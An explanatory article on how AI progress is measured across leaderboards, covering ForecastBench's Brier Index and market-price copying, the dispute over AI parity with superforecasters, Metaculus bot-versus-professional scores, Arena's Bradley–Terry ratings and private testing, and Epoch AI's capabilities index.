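Changing the constant doesn't affect the ranking on any given day, but like other re-basings, it can hide progress from anyone who records the best score at each date. In April, the best AI system on market questions, from Cassi AI, had an index of 75.8. In August, a newer Cassi system had 76.6, which looks like a gain of only 0.8 points.

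The result is very different without the constant. The older system's adjusted score was about +0.0025, slightly worse than the market, and the newer one's was −0.0220. If the constant had stayed at its April value, the newer system would have scored 81.5, a gain of 5.7 points, and would still have passed the superforecasters, who would have stayed at 80.3.

The constant also changes the size of the gaps between index scores. The superforecasters' index was 4.0 points above what the market price would have scored in April and 3.3 points above it in August, although the difference in Brier scores was the same.

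Readers can avoid both problems by tracking the adjusted score before the constant is applied, or by recalculating every past index with a single constant. They also have to watch for a change of metric. Dominus found that the institute's leaderboard file switches from Brier scores to the Brier Index on 4 March 2026 but keeps the same column names, so scores jump from about 0.1 to about 70.

### Copying the market price

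An entrant can do well on market questions by repeating the price it sees. Bastani and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, the best model on the tournament board in October 2025, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that the tactic works because markets are accurate, but reveals little about a model's own ability.

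The institute runs some models on the same questions with and without the price, so Dominus could estimate how much seeing the price improves their forecasts. The models' median index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9 in August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that.

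More recent market prices are more accurate forecasts. Across 3,175 resolved questions, the price on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older price that entrants saw. This is a difference of 1.3 points on the August scale, so a system that looks up the latest price gets a better score without being any better at forecasting. The newer Cassi system led the superforecasters by only one point on market questions.

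Cassi scored more than four points above what copying even the latest prices would have scored, so copying alone can't explain its result. Outside entrants don't publish what information their systems used, so Dominus could measure only how closely forecasts resembled prices. The superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned the market in their written explanations.

It is less certain that anyone on the board beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions and found 442 that were significantly worse than the market price on the due date. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better. Cassi's newer system and the superforecasters passed without that correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. About two entries would be expected to pass by chance. But other people had singled out these two before Dominus ran the tests,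 so their uncorrected results are stronger evidence than if Dominus had picked the best two of 527.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) instead measured how much a model's forecast helps predict outcomes when the market price is already known. Over 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, the models' forecasts added almost nothing, and newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters' forecasts added about 75 times as much as the models' did.

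That ratio comes from one round with 56 market questions, and the institute ran most of the models itself, without tools. Systems from outside teams did slightly better, though the difference almost disappears without their best round. Vaticinus Research also develops its own forecasting systems. Still, the finding fits Dominus's results from the paired runs, in which models given the price did worse than the price itself.

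### The dispute over parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and Cassi AI had now passed them on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often need judgement about unusual events.

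For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests did not detect a difference, but with so few human forecasts they could easily have missed one. In April, the 95% interval for the superforecasters' market score ran from 76.3 to 85.8. The institute noted that many of the intervals overlapped substantially and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warned that the comparison with 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

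Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the claim later that month in *Not So Fast*, which argued that the institute was comparing constantly improving systems with forecasts people had made two years earlier. The superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although research has found that teams do better, and had little chance to update their forecasts. In April, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already said that an average of about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure. Even Good Judgment's most basic projects normally use at least 16.

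Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but these are reasonable objections to the claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasting. They matter less for the narrower claim that AI systems now match the median of superforecasters who worked alone in July 2024. That claim still depends on linking questions from two years.

For dataset questions, a chain of intermediate models links newer models to the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues noted in 2025 that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models." The chain has since grown longer, because a model that was new in July 2024 stops counting towards difficulty estimates a year later, and newer models have to connect the questions it answered to those of 2026.

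Each model can become outdated during its year in the estimates, as model A did in the example, and the resulting errors would all favour later entrants. These errors may be small, because the prompt for a dataset question includes the current value of whatever the question is about. The institute hasn't published a figure like PISA's link error to show how much uncertainty the chain adds.

The adjustment for market questions doesn't use the chain, but it assumes that markets are as accurate in 2026 as they were in 2024. If traders have become more accurate, perhaps because they use AI themselves, beating the market by the same margin is now harder and the adjustment underrates new systems. If the newer questions attract less careful trading, the adjustment overrates new systems.

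Good Judgment also complained that the July announcement didn't mention price copying. It pointed to a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market while relying heavily on market-based forecasts. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. It gives the example of September 2025, when they were certain of a rate cut and the market put the chance in the low 90s. A forecast of 92% for an event that happens has a Brier score of only 0.006, so this one success is very little evidence of an advantage.

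Researchers can avoid having to link different questions by giving a new system the questions that superforecasters already answered. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) did this, and its system had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from Metaculus, does not accept such results as proof of parity and calls for tests on events that haven't happened yet. A system that searches the web after an event may find the outcome. Murphy used four safeguards against this in a similar test, but an audit still found later information in 1.5% of the search results that remained.

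The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by early December. On 19 November the blogger Scott Alexander, who had recently spoken to people at the institute, still cited the July post as evidence that AI matches top human forecasters (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026). Metaculus, which gives professional forecasters and bots the same new questions, found the professionals ahead in summer 2026 by a margin far too small to be significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

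In a new round, people and current systems would answer the same questions, so comparing them would not require a chain of models. The round may still be too small to show which is better. In August 2026, the newer Cassi system led the superforecasters by about 0.005 in adjusted Brier score on market questions. Distinguishing a lead of that size from chance would take roughly 700 resolved market questions, if the gap between the two varies from question to question about as much as the gap between the superforecasters and the market. The superforecasters' 2024 round has produced 57 resolved market questions so far.

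## Scoring models against each other or against people

In Metaculus's forecasting tournaments, professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same new questions, so nobody has to compare forecasts made two years apart. If a round is hard, both groups score badly, but the difference between them can stay the same, so Metaculus doesn't need to estimate how hard each question was. The drawback is that every score depends on who else takes part.

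Metaculus starts from $\ln p_i$, the logarithm of the probability that forecaster $i$ gave to whatever actually happened. The *peer score* compares this with the average for the other $n-1$ forecasters:

$$\text{peer}_i = 100\left(\ln p_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq i} \ln p_k\right)$$

On each question, all the entrants' peer scores add up to zero, and a score of zero means average accuracy. As Metaculus explains, its tournament reports mostly use "spot" peer scores, which count only the forecasts in place when a question closes. A *head-to-head score* is the same calculation for two entrants, such as a team of bots and a team of professionals:

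$$\text{head-to-head} = 100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

If the bots give an event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 75%, the bots score −22 if it happens. If it doesn't, they score +47, because they gave the actual outcome a 40% chance and the professionals gave it only 25%.

If each forecaster's log score is their ability minus the question's difficulty, subtracting one forecaster's score from another's removes the difficulty and leaves only the difference in ability. But a forecaster's peer score can change while their forecasts stay equally good. A bot that always gives 60% to the actual outcome has a peer score of +18 if the others typically give it 50%, and −10 if they typically give it 66%.

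The subtraction also works imperfectly when answers are nearly certain. If the bots give the actual outcome a 97% probability and the professionals give it 99%, the bots score only −2. A round with many such questions would narrow the gap between the two teams' scores even if no bot had improved.

### Bots against professional forecasters

In each round, about ten professionals forecast roughly 100 of the tournament's questions. Metaculus combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median, and does the same for a team of leading bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their scores on the other questions, so a bot can't get onto the team through luck on the questions the professionals also forecast.

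| Round | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Yes-or-no questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −9.8 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | −14.8 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | −2.5 |

The first comparison used 113 questions, according to Metaculus, and the three most recent used 96, 93 and 99. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they gave it about 1% less.

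Language models improved a great deal between mid-2024 and mid-2025, yet the bots seemed to fall further behind. One possible reason is that Metaculus asked only yes-or-no questions in 2024 and added multiple-choice and numeric ones in 2025. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) reports that the bots scored −37.5 on 24 multiple-choice questions that quarter, compared with −9.8 on 48 yes-or-no questions. The yes-or-no score had hardly changed since the previous quarter, so the new question types account for nearly all of the fall in the overall score from −8.9 to −17.7.

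They account for only about half of the fall from Q4 2024 to Q2 2025, because by then the bots were also doing worse on yes-or-no questions. Metaculus suggests the professionals had improved. They could see and discuss each other's forecasts, and those Metaculus asked said learning to work as a team had helped them more than AI tools had. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with head-to-head scores, which fall whether the professionals get better or the bots get worse. A test would need an entrant that never changes, such as a simple rule that always uses the past frequency of similar events as its forecast.

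The widening may also have been chance. The change from Q4 2024 to Q2 2025 was −11 points, with a 95% margin of about 13. If the true score had been the same in all four quarters, differences this large or larger would occur about 30% of the time. Metaculus noted that the true score might have been −15 throughout.

### The narrower gap of 2026

The rise of nearly 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is harder to attribute to chance, since its 95% margin is only about 9 points. The mix of questions doesn't explain it either. Spring 2026 had fewer multiple-choice questions, but giving them the same weight as in Q2 2025 would lower the bots' score by only about 0.2 points.

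More predictable questions could explain part of the change. The standard deviation of the head-to-head scores, calculated from the confidence intervals, fell from about 42 points to 18, so the two teams disagreed much less. If every gap had simply shrunk in that proportion, the bots would have scored about −9, which is still below the entire spring interval.

Metaculus has chosen the bot team the same way since Q1 2025, and its size seems to matter little. In spring 2026 the best bot on its own scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

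In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked individual people and bots together by total score. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and two bots beat the tenth. In both of the early 2025 rounds, all ten professionals had beaten every bot. The bot team may have come closer to the professionals than individual bots did because combining forecasts cancels some of their separate errors. Professionals who have already read one another's forecasts probably gain less from combining them.

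The ranking by total score also favours entrants who answer every question. A bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the professionals but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions. Its average is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11 to 35.

Metaculus's series has no figure for the second half of 2025, so it can't show whether the gap closed gradually or suddenly. In the summer 2026 round, the professionals' lead was again too small to be significant, which makes it less likely that the spring result was a fluke.

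### Bots that stayed nearly the same

Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which share a prompt but use different models. It has kept one on GPT-4o since the first round, which makes it a rough control. If this nearly unchanged bot falls in the rankings, the others have probably improved. A second long-running bot uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Round | GPT-4o bot | Share of field below it | Claude 3.5 Sonnet bot | Share of field below it |
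|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th of 55 | 93% | 13th of 55 | 76% |
| Q4 2024 | 17th of 44 | 61% | 42nd of 44 | 5% |
| Q1 2025 | 44th of 45 | 2% | 34th of 45 | 24% |
| Q2 2025 | 82nd of 96 | 15% | 54th of 96 | 44% |

The GPT-4o bot fell from near the top to near the bottom, which is evidence that the field got stronger, but the entire fall had happened by Q1 2025. Between the last two rounds, both bots moved up relative to the field. Metaculus had increased its own bots from 11 to 42, some running weak models, so there were more entrants to beat.

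Metaculus gives several reasons for calling the evidence for improvement weak. Ranks depend on when competitors join and leave, because a late entrant starts with zero points, in the middle of the table. OpenAI made slight changes to GPT-4o during the year. Metaculus also changed the bot's news source after the first round and later altered its prompt to handle the new question types.

Bots could also overtake Metaculus's GPT-4o bot without using a better model. Wilson and Bash point out that a hobbyist's bot came 8th in Q1 2025 using only GPT-4o and its smaller version, with better prompts and tools, while Metaculus's bot came 44th.

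Metaculus's bot based on OpenAI's o3 is a more useful control for the change in 2026. It came 2nd of 96 in Q2 2025 but was outside the top 20 of 173 in spring 2026. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since twice as many outside bots entered. But among Metaculus's 65 bots, o3 came 4th, scoring very close to the newer GPT-5.2. Spring 2026 was also the first round in which none of Metaculus's bots reached the top ten. Outside teams therefore seem to have gained more from better research and better ways of combining forecasts than Metaculus did from putting newer models into its simple bots.

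### Ratings from votes

On Arena, both models in a contest answer the same request, so a hard request affects both. Arena turns visitors' votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. If $\theta_i$ is model $i$'s strength, the chance that it beats model $j$ is:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of an item. Arena publishes the strengths on a scale where one logit is about 174 points. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 200-point lead means winning 76%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared directly.

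As in the Rasch model, Arena's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. If all the models on the site improved equally overnight, visitors would see better answers, but win rates would stay the same. Arena can therefore measure progress only by comparing new models with older ones, either directly or through a chain of other models.

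Someone also has to choose the zero point. If a leaderboard sets the average rating to a fixed number, adding a strong model lowers the ratings of the existing ones. Suppose three models are rated 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and a new model is 300 points stronger than the best of them. Keeping the average at 1,000 lowers the first three to 800, 900 and 1,000.

Arena's FastChat code fixed the rating of one model, Mixtral 8x7B from December 2023, at 1,114. Strong new models therefore don't automatically lower the other ratings, but the whole scale depends on how Mixtral compares with the rest. If Mixtral beats another model 40% of the time on everyday conversation and 20% of the time on hard programming, the other model leads by 70 points in conversation and 241 in programming. As visitors ask for more programming, the ratings of newer models rise relative to Mixtral's if Mixtral is still competing.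 If Arena has retired it, its record still reflects the older mix of requests.

### Changing requests and changing rules

The mix of requests has changed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The share in Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Requests involving mathematics, programming and longer conversations also became more common.

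The researchers simulated what happens when Arena retires a model while the mix of tasks is changing. Four models competed at two kinds of task, with the first kind more common at the start and the second more common later. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% on the second. When all four competed throughout, the Bradley–Terry ranking reflected both kinds of task. When the researchers removed one model halfway through, the order of the others changed, because that model's old results still counted towards their ratings.

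The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena. Arena does often retire models. By Singh and colleagues' count, it had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

Arena also changes how it collects and analyses votes. The *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 Arena began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into contests partway through. Requests in these chats tend to be longer and harder, and are more often about programming. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry calculation for each bias. It also planned to add votes from the previous two months, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

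Earlier changes also affected existing votes. Arena, then called LMArena, strengthened its filter for repeated requests in July 2025, and the filter removes about 10% of all votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Later that month, the site began giving less weight to contests between models that appear often. A rating saved in 2024 therefore isn't directly comparable with one published today, even for the same model. It is better to compare ratings from a single day's leaderboard, although the older models' ratings will still come mostly from older requests.

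*Style control* is another change that affects comparisons over time. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, introduced it because voters may prefer an answer for its length or formatting. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Suppose a new model wins 60% of its contests with an old one, which gives it a 70-point lead. If 26 of those points (0.15 logits) come from its longer answers, style control reduces the lead to 44 points.

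Without style control, ratings can rise because developers have taught their models to write longer, more heavily formatted answers. But style control may also hide some real improvement, since an answer can be longer because it contains more useful information. Because the two versions measure different things, a trend should use only one of them. In August 2025, Arena switched its leaderboard for web-search models back to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings, without style control, after finding that style affected votes differently there.

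### Private tests and published scores

Singh and colleagues' best-known finding is that Arena let companies test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publish only the score of the one they released. From January to March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private models from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They also found 16 Meta models on Arena's image-understanding leaderboard, bringing Meta's total to 43. They identified the owners partly by asking the models who had made them, so some attributions may be wrong.

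The best of several scores is too high on average, even if all the models are equally good. If voting noise gives each rating a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating among 10 identical models will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest among 27 about 20 points. A company that tests more models each year can therefore appear to improve even if its models do not.

To test this on the real site, the researchers entered the same model from the AI company Cohere twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

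Arena replied, correctly, that the identical models' scores were within their margins of error of about 20 points each. But a company that can withdraw the lower score benefits from that error.

The size of the benefit is more doubtful. In one place, Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 models, and in another, about 50 points from testing 20. If both figures describe the same simulation, at least one must be wrong, because testing more models can't reduce the expected maximum. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade as new votes came in.

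Arena's figure is plausible for voting noise alone. A rating from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would be rated about 14 points too high. A 100-point gain from picking the best of 10 models would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than noise could produce with that many votes. Voters would have to like some of the models more than others, in which case the winner's high Arena rating would be accurate and would persist as new votes came in.

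A model tuned for human preference may be no better at anything else. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its high-scoring Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

Access to Arena's data may help companies tailor their models in this way. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a small model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 Arena requests. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. Arena pointed out that a language model, not human voters, had judged the Arena-Hard answers. This limits what the experiment shows about real ratings, but the contrast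 with MMLU still suggests that some gains on Arena don't carry over to other tests.

Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, while Arena was defending its own product. They disagree mainly over Arena's policy on private testing, which anyone can check. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private score and limit private tests, for example to three models at a time. Willison criticised Arena's first response for ignoring the incentive to test many models and hide the weaker results.

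Arena has adopted a milder remedy. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. If the earlier votes stay in the calculation, an equal number of new votes would halve the bias. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April, still lets companies test several unreleased models, see the results privately and withdraw models before testing ends. Arena also promises to list retired models publicly, and it removes any model that differs from the version it tested. Readers can therefore trust a settled score more than they could in early 2025, but they still can't see how many private attempts came before it.

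### A fixed set of opponents

A leaderboard can keep the advantages of direct comparison and avoid much of the drift by giving every new model the same opponents. Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) do this in *JP-TL-Bench* for translation between Japanese and English. They tested nearly 200 models and chose 20 as permanent opponents, with win rates spread fairly evenly from about 2% to 96%. A new model translates 70 passages, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each translation with those of the 20 opponents. This takes 1,400 judgements and costs about $7.

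Lin and Lensenmayer calculate each newcomer's rating separately, using only its own results and the saved results among the 20 opponents, so adding another newcomer can't change it. They also keep the opponents' translations, so it doesn't matter if a company withdraws one of the models. But this requires using the same 70 passages every time, and newer models may have trained on those passages, since the benchmark is public. The judge also has to stay the same. It is one of the 20 opponents, so it may favour its own style.

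Arena announced on 18 November that it now ties the scores on its AI agent leaderboard to a set of established models, so that a model's score doesn't fall just because the average entrant has improved (reproduced in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, 2026).

A fixed set of opponents becomes less useful when new models beat nearly all of them. On translation into Japanese, Gemini 3 Pro scores 9.99 out of 10 and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 9.97. Their win rates are 97.5% and 96.6%, a difference of about six losses in nearly 700 comparisons. Most of a strong new model's 1,400 judgements are against opponents it was almost certain to beat, and only the few against the best opponents help to rank it. If two new models won every comparison, nobody could tell from the results which was better.

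The maintainers then have to add stronger opponents, and Lin and Lensenmayer warn that scores from an entirely new set won't be directly comparable with the old ones. The maintainers could link the two sets by first running the new opponents against the old ones, which would cost about $140 for 20 models at the current price. But some of the new opponents would have to be weak enough to lose fairly often to the old ones, so the maintainers need to do this before the best models become much stronger than the old set.

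## Joining many benchmarks on one scale

A fixed set of opponents, like a fixed set of questions, covers only a limited range of ability. Benchmarks of different difficulty can together cover a much wider range if some models have scores on both an easier benchmark and a harder one. Wright's mathematics tests linked first-graders to eighth-graders this way, through the tests in between.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models. Three of the five researchers worked at Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, and the other two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They used existing scores to estimate one ability value for each model and one difficulty value for each benchmark, on the same latent scale. Epoch AI uses a version of this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new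 results come in.

### The formula

The method predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's ability, which Ho and colleagues call capability, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. The formula adds a slope, $\alpha_b$, to the Rasch model to set how sharply scores rise with ability. If a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability can take a model from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard questions makes the slope shallow.

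Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale. One is ARC-AGI and the other is WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

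The best models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so a benchmark like ARC-AGI separates them well for about a year, and one like WeirdML does so for two and a half years.

The formula treats each benchmark as a single item. Using average scores let Ho and colleagues include many benchmarks that have no published results for each question. But splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles its influence, even though the questions and answers stay the same.

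### Fitting it to 1,324 scores

The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores were available, about a fifth. Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks and the estimates for them are unreliable.

The software starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then takes a few seconds to adjust them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on large values.

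Shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change any predictions, so Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. That leaves 253 numbers to estimate, with about five benchmark scores for each.

### Two models with no benchmark in common

Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark and scored 60%, while a new model took only a hard one and scored 70%. A third model took both, scoring 90% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and slope 2, and the hard one has slope 4, an analyst can work along the chain by dividing the logit of each score by the slope:

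| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's ability | 0 + 0.41/2 | 0.20 |
| Third model's ability | 0 + 2.20/2 | 1.10 |
| Hard benchmark's difficulty | 1.10 + 1.39/4 | 1.45 |
| New model's ability | 1.45 + 0.85/4 | 1.66 |

The new model is about 1.5 units ahead, although its raw score is only ten points higher. It would have scored about 96% on the easy benchmark, and the old model would have scored under 1% on the hard one.

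The answer depends on the slope of the hard benchmark, which the third model's scores alone can't determine. With a slope of 2 instead of 4, the new model would be 2.0 units ahead. A second linking model would help to estimate the slope. If it scored 80% on the easy benchmark, it should score about 5% on the hard one with a slope of 4, or 10% with a slope of 2. A five-percentage-point difference in one low score therefore changes the estimated gap by more than half a unit, about as much as the best models gain in a year. The real data are more reliable than this example because many models link most pairs of benchmarks, but sparsely connected benchmarks have the same problem.

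### About half a unit a year

Looking only at models that were the best yet when released, Ho and colleagues found that ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The method uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume that newer models are better. Some of the estimates:

| Model | Estimated ability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 |
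| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 2.65 |

A year's gain is about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so the leading companies were probably only months apart.

A unit has no meaning outside the scale, so Ho and colleagues compared abilities with METR's time horizons, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and checked it on the rest:

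$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

The fit had an R² of 0.85, so ability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, while METR's estimate at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. The paper's main text gives five months, but a footnote with the calculation gives four.

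Single benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. These figures are weaker support for the joint scale than they seem, because both ability and time horizons have risen steeply since 2023, and any two measures that rise together will be highly correlated. A harder test would be to use the scale to predict which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon.

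### The index in late 2026

Epoch AI sets its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Judging by the paper's estimates for those two models, one of its units is about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points. These are some of the record scores in Epoch AI's trend data from the summer of 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
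| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Epoch AI fits separate trends to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to other models. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models. An Epoch AI analysis that split the record by date instead found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after.

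Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Five months of improvement at 14 points a year would have raised Claude Fable 5's score to only about 168. Bogaart and colleagues also wrote that the record was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but cautioned that it was just one data point.

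Shortly before this, Epoch AI switched to Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each ability, difficulty and slope instead of a single best estimate. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. For example, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

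### One number for many abilities

Because every benchmark's curve rises with the same ability, the formula predicts that the stronger of two models will score higher on every benchmark, but real models don't follow this rule. Ho and colleagues looked for exceptions in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated more on programming and Google DeepMind more on images.

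They argue that one number is still a good summary, since the formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. They also cite their colleague Greg Burnham, who found that two patterns explained most of the variation in nearly the same data. One was general ability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strength in programming combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

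Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, and its *Data Insights* page also refers to one for cybersecurity. The leading model can differ between indexes. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low general score even if it is excellent in its own field.

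A single number can also hide differences in the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on the general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, but not on an index built from WeirdML. The first three draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models by trial and error because software can check the answers automatically. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

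### Scores near zero or 100%

When every model does badly on a new benchmark, its difficulty is hard to estimate because low scores provide little evidence about the slope. If the best model scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is about 1.0 unit above the model's ability with a slope of 4, but 1.9 units above it with a slope of 2. At 0.55 units a year, that difference is more than a year and a half of progress.

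Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, and the error bars for these benchmarks are much wider in their plots. The overestimate matters little while every model fails, but the first model to do well may look stronger than it is until results from other models bring the estimated difficulty down.

Scores near 100% cause the opposite problem. The Bayesian version can't use a score of exactly 0 or 100%, so Epoch AI changes these to 0.1% and 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope, a score of 99.9% corresponds to an ability of 178, and a score of 99% to 167. The apparently minor choice between these two values therefore changes the implied ability by 11 points, although a model's other scores would reduce the effect on its overall estimate. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores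 are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticizes this choice.

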